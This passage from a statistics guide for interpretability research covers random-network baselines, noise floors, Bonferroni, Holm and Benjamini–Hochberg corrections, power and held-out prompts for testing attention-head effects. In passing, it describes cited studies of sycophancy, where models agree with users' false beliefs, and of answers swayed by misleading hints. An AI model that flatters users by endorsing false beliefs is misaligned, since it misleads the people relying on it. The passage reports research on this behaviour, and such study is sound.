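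The paper's appendix gives three examples, all using probes rather than attention heads, in which an effect is large compared with chance but much less impressive compared with random networks. In the first, probes used the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

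In the third example, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this only to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the models with randomised layers, so it had learned something about location, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

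*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found the same pattern in a search for meaningful features in individual dimensions of three models' activations. On a scale where chance is 0.5, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and untrained ones 0.60 to 0.68, so roughly a third to a half of the trained models' advantage over chance appeared without training. The paper attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that random layers preserve. It used only one random seed, so it couldn't measure how much the untrained scores vary.

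For attribution shifts, a fully untrained network is probably too easy a comparison. It can't identify the indirect object, so its clean-to-corrupted gap and its heads' shifts should both be close to zero. Almost any head in the trained model, including B, would then stand out. Dividing the shifts by the gap wouldn't help, because the gap would be so small.

Randomising only part of the network would be a harder test. *Dead Salmons* lists several options, including resetting one block of the network, rotating the activations at random and using a partly trained copy of the model. An analyst could apply the first to head B by giving it random weights of the same overall size, leaving the rest of the model unchanged and measuring B's shift again. Rejecting the null hypothesis would suggest that B's learned weights matter, not just its position in the network. The paper's experiments don't cover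 this case, and the random head might disrupt later layers that depend on B's usual output.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests connections between heads in GPT-2 by measuring how closely one head's write directions match another's read directions, then comparing the result with random rotations. For one pair of heads, the trained weights scored 15.7 standard deviations above the average of 4,000 rotations. However, the paper selects edges using an empirical null rather than the rotations. An empirical null is a reference distribution that analysts usually estimate from the bulk of the observed scores. It is stricter if trained heads generally share directions more than random ones would, since an ordinary pair could then score far above the rotations.

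*Dead Salmons* gives a formula that allows up to 5% of random networks to pass at the 5% level. Its claim that no such artefacts can remain when the test randomises all the weights is therefore too strong.

### Irrelevant corruption

An analyst can also keep the model and the head as they are and change a word that shouldn't affect the answer. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing "drink" with "book" leaves Mary as the right answer. If x″ is the prompt with this change, the head's irrelevant shift in the noising direction is

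irrelevant shift = L(x) − L(x with h(x″) in place of h(x))

These shifts give a noise floor: they measure how much the head's effect varies when nothing relevant has changed. To test against this floor, for each pair the analyst subtracts the absolute size of the irrelevant shift from that of the ordinary shift, then applies the sign-flip test to the differences. Using absolute sizes is safe here because the differences can still be positive or negative.

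Suppose head B's ordinary shifts average 0.16 logits in absolute size and its irrelevant shifts average 0.15. B then responds about as strongly to the object as to the names. Suppose also that head C has an ordinary shift of 0.40 on its one responsive template, where its irrelevant shifts average 0.01. C clearly responds to the names on that template, though there is no good evidence that it does so on others. The noise floor therefore distinguishes two heads with the same mean shift. However, larger responses to other words could still hide a small consistent shift in B, such as 0.04, so the analyst should also compare the signed means.

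Published studies use similar controls, mostly to check large effects. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, moved the activations of attention heads from one prompt to another to see whether the requested computation moved with them. When the source prompt asked the model to add times and the target asked it to subtract them, the transfer raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209. The increase was 1.338 when the source asked for the same operation as the target and differed only in wording. The heads seemed to carry general information about the prompt rather than the choice between addition and subtraction. Quirke gives no confidence intervals, so the small difference between the two increases means little, but there is no sign that changing the operation had an extra effect.

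Other controls replace more of the prompt:

- *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* takes activations from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. Any effect that remains must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.
- *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patches activations at three token positions and repeats the experiment 50 times per model with activations from a different test item. The original patch had a larger effect than all 50 controls in every model.
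- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) takes activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. This almost never changed the model's rhyme, while the real patch did so up to 96% of the time.

None of these studies uses irrelevant changes to set a noise floor for the small shifts of individual heads, so this use should be regarded as a proposal. The unrelated sentence in *Where's the Plan?* would be a poor choice for this purpose because it changes far more than one word. A fair comparison needs an irrelevant change of about the same size as the deciding one, such as replacing one word with another of the same token length.

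It can be hard to know which words are irrelevant. "Drink" and "book" don't determine who receives the object, but they might make one name slightly more likely than another. Names are harder to classify. The rule for finding the indirect object doesn't depend on them, yet *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuits that attribution patching selected. An analyst could therefore replace both names throughout the clean and corrupted prompts and measure how much each head's shift changes. Testing several irrelevant changes and reporting each separately would show whether the noise floor depends on the choice of word.

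## Testing hundreds of heads at once

A p-value of 0.048, like head B's, is weak evidence when B is the only head tested, and much weaker when B is one of 144. Suppose that no head in GPT-2 small had any effect and the analyst tested each one at the 5% level. The expected number of false positives would be 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95^144 = 0.9994

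Correlation between heads leaves the average number of false positives at 7.2 but changes how they are distributed across samples. In the extreme case that all 144 heads had identical shifts, 95% of samples would give no false positives and the other 5% would give 144.

### Counting the tests

Every correction depends on the size of the family, which is the set of tests that the analyst treats as one search. The family should include every test the analyst would have reported if it had come out significant, even those left out of the paper.

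The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so testing each head at each position takes 2,016 tests. Patching each head's queries, keys and values separately raises this to 6,048, and trying two output metrics raises it to 12,096, of which about 605 would be significant by chance. Testing the 32,491 edges in the GPT-2 small setup of Méloux and colleagues would produce about 1,600 significant results by chance. Choices made before seeing any results, such as settling on the logit difference as the metric, don't add to the count. But an analyst who computes two metrics and reports the better one has to count the tests for both.

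Different tasks can be treated as separate families of tests if each supports its own claim. But if five independent tasks each have a 5% chance of at least one false positive, the chance of at least one across all five is about 23%. A claim that a head matters "on at least one task" therefore needs a correction across all five.

Some scans use a fixed cut-off instead of a significance test. *Borrowed Geometry* removed each of 192 heads in Gemma 4 31B on four tasks, which makes 768 measurements, and counted 141 in which the error rate rose by more than 0.05. The count per task ranged from 1 to 70. With a fixed cut-off, the expected number of false positives depends on how noisy each measurement is, which readers can't work out from the count alone.

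### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 144 heads and a significance level of 0.05, a head passes only if its p-value is at or below 0.05 / 144 = 0.00035. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%. Each head with no effect has at most a 0.00035 chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

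The Holm procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer heads:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), the next with 0.05 / (m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. The heads before it are significant.

Suppose that m₀ of the m heads have no effect. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of them, it has passed at most m − m₀ others, so the cut-off is at most 0.05 / m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values is that small is at most 5%, so the chance of passing any head with no effect is also at most 5%. In a scan where most heads have little effect, Holm gains almost nothing over Bonferroni. After 12 heads have passed, the cut-off has risen only from 0.00035 to 0.00038.

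Both guarantees hold for any correlation between heads. But when heads are positively correlated, both methods are stricter than they need to be, because 144 similar tests give fewer separate chances of a false positive than 144 independent ones.

The same correction applies to confidence intervals. For 100 pairs, Bonferroni widens them from about 2 standard errors on either side of the estimate to about 3.7. Head A's interval becomes 0.61 to 0.99 logits, and head B's becomes −0.03 to 0.11.

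### The maximum statistic

Heads are correlated because the analyst measures them all on the same prompt pairs. A pair with a large clean-to-corrupted gap tends to produce large shifts in many heads, and heads that read the same upstream signal vary together. The maximum-statistic method uses the sign-flip test to measure how much this matters:

1. For each head, divide the mean shift by its standard error and drop the sign. Call the result T(h).
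2. Toss one coin per prompt pair. If it lands tails, reverse the signs of all 144 shifts on that pair.
3. Recompute the 144 ratios from the flipped data and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. The corrected p-value for head h is (k + 1) / (B + 1), where k is the number of recorded maxima at least as large as T(h).

If none of the heads had an effect, the largest ratio in the real data would exceed the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima in only about 5% of samples. If some heads do have effects, their flipped ratios can only raise the recorded maxima, which makes the test stricter for the other heads and so doesn't add false positives. The method makes the same symmetry assumption as the ordinary sign-flip test, but the assumption must hold jointly for all the heads with no effect.

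Step 2 has to use the same coin flip for every head in a pair. If two heads have shifts of 0.30 and 0.25 on one pair, their product is 0.075, and it stays 0.075 when both signs are reversed. The correlation between two heads is calculated from such products, so flipping the signs together preserves it. Separate flips for each head would remove the correlation, and the cut-off would be about as strict as Bonferroni's. If the 144 heads formed 12 independent groups of 12 identical heads, joint flipping would in effect correct for 12 tests, and the required p-value would rise from about 0.00035 to about 0.004.

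Dividing by the standard error matters most for small shifts. With raw means, a dozen heads like A would produce most of the maxima, because their flipped means have a standard deviation of about 0.09 logits. The cut-off would then be about 0.27 logits, so a steady shift of 0.04 logits would fail however precise the measurement.

### The false discovery rate

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads declared significant:

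1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at or below k × 0.05 / m.
3. Declare the heads with ranks 1 to k significant.

The reasoning is a comparison of two counts. If the cut-off is t, at most about m × t heads with no effect will pass by chance. When k heads pass in total, the estimated share of false positives is m × t / k, and the procedure chooses the most lenient cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below 5%. Papers often report the adjusted value, p × m / k, under the name q-value. (The adjustment also takes the smallest such value at that rank or any later one, so the order never changes.)

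The cut-off for one head therefore depends on how many others pass. If no others pass, it is the same as the Bonferroni cut-off. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied models that process gene activity in single cells. One exploratory comparison tested whether attention scores were more accurate for genes that act as "master regulators" than for other regulatory genes. Its p-value of 0.011 was the smallest of 11, so the adjusted value was 0.011 × 11 / 1 = 0.12, as it would be under Bonferroni.

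Correlation matters more here than with Bonferroni. The 5% guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation, but heads that compensate for each other may not meet either condition. To cover every kind of correlation, the analyst can divide the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/144, or 5.55. The guarantee is also an average over samples, so when heads are strongly correlated, most samples may contain no false positives while a few contain many.

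### The three heads after correction

Suppose that 12 of the 144 heads, including A, have p-values of 0.0001, and that C has the next smallest. For the maximum-statistic column, we assume the heads are nearly independent, which puts the cut-off at about 3.7 standard errors.

| Head | Unit | p-value | Bonferroni and Holm | Maximum statistic | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pairs | 0.0001 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
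| B | Pairs | 0.048 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pairs | 0.002 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| C | Templates | 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

B is far from passing any correction. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, its p-value of 0.048 would need a rank of at least 139 out of 144. C is at rank 13, where the cut-off is 13 × 0.05 / 144 = 0.0045, so its p-value of 0.002 passes. It would still pass if only five heads had smaller p-values. Under the stricter version of the procedure, which allows for any correlation between tests, C's cut-off falls to 0.0008 and it fails.

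C passes Benjamini–Hochberg in error because its p-value of 0.002 comes from flipping pairs instead of templates. Multiple-comparison procedures assume the p-values are valid, so they cannot fix this. If the heads are strongly correlated, C could also pass the maximum-statistic test for the same reason. The analyst has to choose the right unit to flip before applying any correction.

Equivalence tests also need correcting when the analyst uses them to pick out negligible heads. The p-value for B's effect being smaller than 0.08 logits was 0.024, well above the corrected threshold of 0.00035. But the analyst needs no correction to claim that all the heads outside a circuit are negligible, if they make that claim only when every one of those heads passes at 5%. If the claim is false, at least one head has a larger effect, and that head has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test.

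### Too few permutations

The smallest p-value that B random flips can produce is 1/(B + 1). With 1,000 flips it is about 0.001, so no head can pass Bonferroni for 144 tests, not even A. No head can pass Holm either, because its first step uses the same cut-off. The table shows the minimum number of flips needed for a head to pass at the 5% level.

| Method | Fewest random flips |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm, 144 heads | 2,879 |
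| Bonferroni or Holm, 32,491 edges | 649,819 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 144 heads, 12 tied at the smallest p-value | 239 |
| Maximum statistic, any number of heads | 19 |

These flip counts are bare minimums. With 2,879 flips, a head passes Bonferroni only if none of its flipped means reaches the real one. A head whose exact p-value is 0.0001 has about a 25% chance of failing because of the random flips alone. Flips are fast to compute, so there is little reason not to use 100,000.

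When the units are ten templates, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.002 no matter how many flips are used, so even head A fails Bonferroni. A head would need at least 13 templates to pass. The maximum-statistic method has an advantage here because it doesn't multiply the p-value by 144, so a head like A could reach a corrected p-value of 0.002 with ten templates.

The same limit applies to comparisons with random controls. Jiang applied the Holm correction to eight tests, each with 500 random controls. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 8 × 1/501 = 0.016, and all eight were 0.02 or below. With 500 controls, no result can pass a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level if there are more than 25 tests, so the same design would find nothing significant in a scan of 144 heads.

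### Choices that add hidden tests

Analysts also multiply their chances by choosing a measure, a cut-off or a layer after looking at the data. *Borrowed Geometry* shows how much this can matter. Besides removing heads, it scored all 192 on how strongly they attend to matching words in 95 English sentences. It then named four heads that did heavy damage when removed from non-language tasks and also ranked high on this text-copying score, at 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st. All four were in the top 38, the heads with at least 1.5 times the average score. If the ranks were random, the probability of this would be

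(38/192) × (37/191) × (36/190) × (35/189) = 0.0013

The paper then recalculated the p-value with 10,000 shuffles of the scores, allowing for other choices that the analyst could have made:

| Choices allowed for | p-value |
|---|---|
| None: text-copying score, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three attention scores | 0.0013 |
| Best of three cut-offs (top 30, 38 or 50) | 0.0037 |
| Both | 0.0133 |

This extends the idea behind the maximum statistic, since each shuffle is scored under every option, just as the real data are. The second row is puzzling, because three independent scores should roughly triple the p-value to 0.004, but the tenfold increase in the last row is about as expected. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the cut-off. Only three of the four heads qualify when the cut-off is the top 30, giving a p-value of 0.012, but adding one more head to the cut-off includes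 all four and lowers the p-value to 0.0006.

The paper states that it fixed the cut-off of 38 in advance, which would make 0.0133 cautious with respect to the cut-off. However, the shuffles keep the four named heads fixed, even though five heads were among the two most damaging on at least one task. The fifth ranked only 114th for text copying. The paper reports that including it raises the original p-value from 0.0013 to 0.006, but doesn't combine this with the other choices. The chance that at least four of five heads fall in the top 50 on at least one of three independent scores is about 0.05. The same calculation for four heads gives 0.0125, close to the paper's 0.0133. This estimate is crude because it gives no credit for clearing the stricter cut-off of 38, but it suggests that the evidence is weaker than even the corrected figure implies. The shuffles also don't account for the choice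 of sequence length, which was 20 for one task and 30 for the others.

Researchers can also make a choice without noticing it. Jiang wanted to test the layer where a probe read a variable most accurately, but in one small model several layers tied at 100%. The selection rule chose layer 2 with two random seeds and layer 3 with the other two. Deleting the probe's direction removed 12% to 14% of the model's above-chance accuracy at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Averaged together, these results would have looked like a difference between training runs. Jiang instead adopted a fixed rule of taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best.

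When an effect is large, it may be enough to report the results for every analysis option. Pandey measured how much the most important heads for two behaviours overlapped, using six cut-offs on ten models. The overlap was significant in every case (p < 0.001).

### Corrections in three 2026 papers

None of the three corrections described here covers a scan of individual heads. Pandey studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 tests, covering three interventions on each of six models. Each test concerned either a whole set of heads or a direction in the model's activations. Fourteen of the 18 adjusted p-values were below 0.05. Two of the other four came from a model that already agreed with the user on every test prompt, and its agreement rate didn't change.

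Based on raw p-values worked out from the adjusted ones, Bonferroni or Holm would have kept 12 results instead of 14. The two lost results had raw p-values of about 0.012 and 0.018. The other 12 were so strong that any correction would have kept them. Some adjusted values in the grid are below 10⁻¹⁶, which no feasible number of resamples could produce by counting, so they must come from a formula such as a normal approximation.

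The correction accounts for the 18 tests but not for the selection of heads from rankings of 208 to 5,120 heads per model. This is reasonable for a claim about the set as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular head in the set has an effect.

Jiang's eight tests cover two tasks, two models and two kinds of random control. They concern directions and subspaces in a layer's activations, not heads. With only eight tests, the Holm correction reduces statistical power little, and the number of random controls limited the tests more than the correction did.

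Kendiukhov treated all 95 p-values in a paper, drawn from 37 analyses, as one family for Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Another 58 results were descriptive and had no p-value. The study ranked 324 attention heads in one model but tested the effects of removing them in groups. Kendiukhov reported 63 of the 95 results as significant, and the main conclusions held under three other definitions of the family.

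The published results can't all come from one correction, though. A raw p-value of 0.068 is adjusted to 0.124, but a larger one, 0.078, is adjusted to only 0.083, and Benjamini–Hochberg never reverses the order of p-values. If 63 of 95 tests pass, the cut-off is at least 63 × 0.05 / 95 = 0.033, yet results with p-values of 0.030, 0.031 and 0.032 are listed as not significant. Kendiukhov may have corrected some groups of tests separately. The main findings have far smaller p-values, so this probably affects only borderline results.

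In the same paper, the best of 18 layers predicted the effects of suppressing genes slightly better than a simple correlation did, with a p-value of 0.0009, or 0.017 after a Bonferroni correction for the search over layers. The advantage reversed in a second dataset, where the experimenters had activated genes instead. The correction could not show whether the result would carry over to a different kind of experiment.

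### Which error to control

The case for Benjamini–Hochberg is strongest when a scan is used only to pick candidates for further testing. A false candidate requires one more experiment, but a head that the scan misses may never be tested again. If the analyst will retest the candidates on new prompts, a few false entries are acceptable, and a false discovery rate of 10% or even 20% may be sensible.

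The argument for family-wise control is that readers treat each named head as a separate claim, such as that head C helps to identify the indirect object. A 5% average error rate over a list is a poor guide to the reliability of its weakest entries, which are usually the small shifts. Suppose that 12 heads have large effects, the other 132 have none, and the tests are independent. Benjamini–Hochberg would add at least one of the 132 to the list in about 45% of samples, compared with about 4.5% for Bonferroni. The false discovery rate would still be below 5%, because one false head is only a thirteenth of the list. A list with many large effects can therefore look reliable even if most of the small effects on it are false.

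Correcting the small heads as a separate family avoids this. Without the 12 strong heads, C would rank first out of 132 and would fail, because it would need a p-value of 0.00038 or lower. The analyst has to define the two groups without using the same data, for example from a published circuit, because removing the obvious heads after seeing the p-values is another hidden choice.

Using both kinds of control in sequence is often better than using only one. If Benjamini–Hochberg selects 13 heads and the analyst retests only those on new prompts, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only 13 tests. The cut-off is then 0.05 / 13 = 0.0038, about 11 times higher than in the full scan, and it still limits the chance of a false positive among the retested heads to 5%.

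## Missed heads, exaggerated effects and held-out prompts

Head B fails every correction for 144 tests, but it might well fail even if its effect is real. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. To calculate it for B, suppose B's shifts have a true mean of 0.04 logits and a standard deviation of 0.20.

### Power and sample size

With 100 pairs, B's standard error is 0.02, so its true mean is two standard errors above zero. The Bonferroni threshold for 144 tests is 3.58 standard errors. B passes only if chance raises its sample mean by another 1.58 standard errors, which happens in about 6% of samples. The general formula is

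power = P(Z > c − μ√n / s)

where Z follows a standard bell curve and c is the threshold in standard errors. Solving for the number of pairs that gives 80% power, a common target, we get

n = [(c + 0.84) × s / μ]²

The 0.84 is used because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For B, n is about 490.

| Number of tests | Threshold (standard errors) | Power with 100 pairs | Pairs for 80% power |
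|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 52% | 200 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 15% | 370 |
| 144 | 3.58 | 6% | 490 |
| 32,491 | 4.81 | 0.3% | 800 |

These figures treat the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from 100 pairs raises the threshold for 144 tests to about 3.7 and lowers the power slightly. Testing 32,491 edges instead of 144 heads less than doubles the number of pairs needed, but halving the true mean quadruples it.

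Correlation within templates can change the number of pairs needed much more. B has no template effect, so 490 pairs are enough however they are spread over templates. If its shifts had a correlation of 0.1 within templates and each template supplied ten pairs, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the analyst would need about 930 pairs from 93 templates. Adding names to the original ten templates wouldn't be enough, because even an unlimited number of pairs would leave a standard error of 0.02, the same as with 100 independent pairs.

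For head C, the count is in templates instead of pairs. If one template in ten responds, the formula gives about 180.

### Why the shifts that pass are too large

To pass the Bonferroni threshold with 100 pairs, B needs a sample mean of at least 3.58 × 0.02 = 0.072 logits. Its true mean is 0.04, so every sample in which it passes overestimates the effect by nearly 80% or more. The average estimate among those samples is

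0.04 + 0.02 × 0.115 / 0.057 = 0.08 logits

where 0.115 is the height of the bell curve 1.58 standard deviations from its centre, and 0.057 is the power. The expected estimate is therefore twice the true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The exaggeration ratio is the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the true size. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a paper on randomised medical trials, notes that at a fixed significance level this ratio depends only on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero, and falls as power rises. At the 5% level with 13% power, the ratio is about 2.9. For B under the Bonferroni threshold, it falls from 2 with 100 pairs to about 1.08 with 490.

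The ratio depends on the significance threshold as well as on power. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, in which significant estimates were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% had the wrong sign. B's power is also 6%, but its significant estimates are much less exaggerated and would almost never have the wrong sign. At the 5% level, power that low means that the true effect is only about a quarter of a standard error. B's true mean is two standard errors from zero, and its power is low because the threshold is strict.

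A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse for any given head. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that corrections for multiple comparisons lower the power, and that confidence intervals for significant results contain the true value too rarely when power is below 50%. B's significant estimates would average 0.055 logits without a correction, compared with 0.08 with one. When B passes the corrected threshold, the ordinary 95% interval contains its true mean only about 56% of the time. The wider Bonferroni interval contains it more than 99% of the time, so it is safer to report for a head found by a scan.

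An exaggerated estimate can also make the next experiment too small. Suppose an analyst uses B's estimate of 0.08 to plan a single follow-up test at the 5% level. The formula gives 49 pairs for 80% power, but the true power is about 29%. If the follow-up fails, B may look like a false positive when the sample was too small. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) shows that judging replicability from significant estimates generally leads to this overconfidence.

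*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes it as a fallacy to conclude that an effect must be especially strong because it was found despite low power, since noise can also push an estimate past the significance threshold.

### The same bias in a top-ten list

Skipping significance tests doesn't prevent the winner's curse. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggerated effects to selective attention to a subset of the results, not to sampling or p-values. Ranking heads is selective in the same way.

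Suppose the 132 heads outside the strong group have independent shifts with true means of zero and the same scatter as B's. With 100 pairs, the ten highest sample means would average about 0.037 logits, and the top one would be about 0.052. This list would look almost exactly like a list of ten heads with effects like B's, even though none of its heads has an effect. On new prompts, the same ten would average about zero.

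The bias is smaller but still large if the heads do have effects. Let the true means follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation τ of 0.02, equal to the standard error. The top ten would then have an average estimate of about 0.052 and an average true mean of about 0.026. An analyst can correct for this by shrinking each estimate:

shrunken estimate = sample mean × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here the factor is one half. Shrinkage uses all the prompts, but the analyst has to estimate τ and assume a shape for the distribution of true effects. A bell curve would poorly fit a model with a dozen strong heads and many weak ones.

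### Selecting on one set of prompts and testing on another

Held-out prompts remove the bias without that assumption. The analyst selects heads on a discovery set, then estimates and tests their shifts on prompts not used in the selection. The luck that raised a head's mean in the discovery set doesn't carry over, so its held-out mean is unbiased. This holds only if the analyst reports the held-out estimate for every selected head, because reporting only those that pass the second test brings back the winner's curse.

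The held-out test also needs to correct only for the selected heads. If the analyst selects every head with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 in the discovery set, the candidates are the 12 strong heads, about seven others by chance, and sometimes B. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 3.58 to 3.02 standard errors.

Each half of the data has fewer pairs, though, and B must pass two tests. If the analyst splits 490 pairs in half, B has an 88% chance of selection and then a 54% chance of passing the held-out test. The overall power to detect B is about 48%, compared with 80% for a single scan of all 490 pairs. To get back to 80%, the analyst needs about 780 pairs.

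With activation patching, the two-stage design can take less compute despite its larger sample, because the second stage patches only the candidates. Scanning 144 heads on 490 pairs takes about 70,600 patched runs. Scanning 144 heads on 390 pairs and then patching 20 candidates on another 390 takes about 64,000. Splitting the prompts is therefore worthwhile for tasks with computer-generated prompts, where extra pairs are easy to produce. With a fixed set of 100 pairs, splitting leaves almost no chance of confirming a head like B.

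The analyst should fix the split before measuring any head, as Huang did, but a single split cannot show whether another would have selected different heads.

### Holding out templates

A random split of pairs puts all ten templates in both halves. The template that C responds to would then supply about five pairs to each half, and C's mean would be about 0.04 in both. This would show only that C responds to the same sentence frame with different names, but it could be mistaken for a successful replication.

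If the analyst splits by template instead, C has a mean of 0.08 on the five templates that include the responsive one and zero on the other five, which shows that C's effect depends on the template. Five templates are too few to test C's effect in general. But the analyst can leave out each template in turn, select heads on the other nine and measure them on the one left out.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran a similar test across types of misleading hint. They studied questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt hints at a wrong option, for instance when the user suggests it. They ranked heads by how many of these changed answers each one reversed when patched, then patched the top eight together on held-out cases. In three models, this reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across four types of hint, while patching random sets of eight heads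 reversed at most 8%. When they selected heads without using one type of hint, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changed answers for that type in the two models tested. This is better evidence of a shared effect than a test on new questions with familiar hints, but it applies to the set of heads, not to each head individually.

In the Llama model, they had also used two of every ten held-out cases for selection. This overlap can't explain the result. The lowest of the three overall figures was 69%, so even if patching had reversed every shared case, it would still have reversed about 61% of the rest.

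### Reporting a null result

"No significant effect" means little without the size of effect that the test could have found. For heads with B's scatter, a scan of 144 heads on 100 pairs has 80% power for a true mean of

(3.58 + 0.84) × 0.02 = 0.088 logits

or 2.2% of the gap. This isn't an upper limit, since the scan would still miss one such head in five. For an upper limit, the analyst can use the confidence interval. B's 90% interval ends at 0.073 logits, so a fair report would be that B's mean shift is probably no larger than 0.073.

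Makou and colleagues reported the first kind of figure when they tested whether circuits work better on the token-frequency band they came from. They made 15 paired comparisons per model (five conditions in each of three data draws), and the differences had standard deviations of 0.019 to 0.039. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, these values give the 80%-power range of 0.013 to 0.026 mentioned earlier.

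The researchers call these figures nominal because the calculation treats the 15 differences as independent, even though they come from only three draws and share circuits. If differences from the same draw had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple and the range would become about 0.023 to 0.045. The test did find a small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in all five models, but it disappeared when the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts.

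### Looking for components that a gradient missed

A scan based on attribution patching can also miss a head because the gradient estimate is wrong. Checking the highest-scoring components by activation patching exposes false positives but not the components that scored too low. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a diagnostic that puts an upper limit on the effects of the missed ones:

1. Rank the components by their gradient estimates and set aside the top K. In one demonstration, K was 1,024.
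2. Pick a random prompt pair and a random subset of the remaining components, including each with a small probability such as 3%. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect. Repeat many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Choose a size θ and test the null hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least θ, using t = (θ − |difference|) / SE.
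5. Take the largest p-value over all the components. If it is below 0.01, conclude with 99% confidence that none of them has an effect as large as θ.
6. Find the lowest θ for which this works, and report it as the upper limit.

This is a form of equivalence test, so having too few samples leads to a high limit instead of false reassurance. It needs no multiple-comparison correction because every component has to pass.

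The diagnostic's main assumption is that the effects of patched components roughly add up. Backup heads violate this assumption, and the resulting bias grows with the inclusion probability and the total interaction with other components. The diagnostic also measures a signed average over prompts, so a head like C can appear negligible. Kramár and colleagues recommend running the diagnostic when missing a component would matter. It makes most sense for very large sets, such as individual neurons at every token position. With 144 heads, an analyst can usually patch each one.

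Two later papers approach the problem differently. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate a reliability score from the curvature of the model's response:

reliability score = |second-order term| / |gradient estimate|

A score near zero suggests that the gradient estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Small shifts tend to get high scores because the denominator is small, so for estimates near zero the researchers advise using a limit on the absolute error instead. This limit can fail in practice because it depends on a smoothness constant that they estimated from three points. The resulting bound on the remaining error held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2.

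Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components from every part of the ranking, including the bottom. They add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked, because many of the gradient errors on a single prompt have the same sign. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

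For attention heads, they instead learned a separate correction for each head from earlier prompts. On a factual-completion task, this reduced the error of the average effects on new prompts by 75% to 79%. Separate corrections are safer for small shifts than a common one. If the common correction were based on a median error of 0.03 logits, it would give a false shift of 0.03 to a component whose effect had been correctly estimated as zero.

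## Stability thresholds for heads and circuits

When an analyst repeats a circuit analysis on new prompts, a head's attribution may keep its sign but change rank, or the head may keep roughly the same rank but drop out of the selected set. The set as a whole may change even if most heads stay in it. Papers often use "stability" to describe consistency in sign, rank, a head's membership in the set, or the whole set, but a small shift can pass a test for one of these and fail the tests for the others.

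Suppose that 12 of the 144 heads, including A, have large shifts. The other 132 have the same scatter as B and, except for B itself, a true mean of zero. The analyst bootstraps the 100 pairs and selects the 20 heads with the highest means each time. In a typical sample, the resamples look like this:

| Property | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sign | All resamples | 98% of resamples |
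| Rank (middle 90% of resamples) | Within the top 12 | About 14th to 66th |
| In the top 20 | All resamples | 42% of resamples |

The same 20 heads almost never recur together, because different weak heads fill the last eight places each time. Even if ten heads each had an independent 95% chance of selection, all ten would recur together only about 60% of the time.

### Fixed cut-offs and top-k selection

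A fixed cut-off keeps every head whose mean shift is above a chosen value. With a cut-off of 0.05 logits, head B passes in about 31% of resamples. With 1,000 pairs and the same sample mean, it would pass in only 6%, so its exclusion would be stable. But if the cut-off is 0.04, B passes about half the time regardless of the number of pairs.

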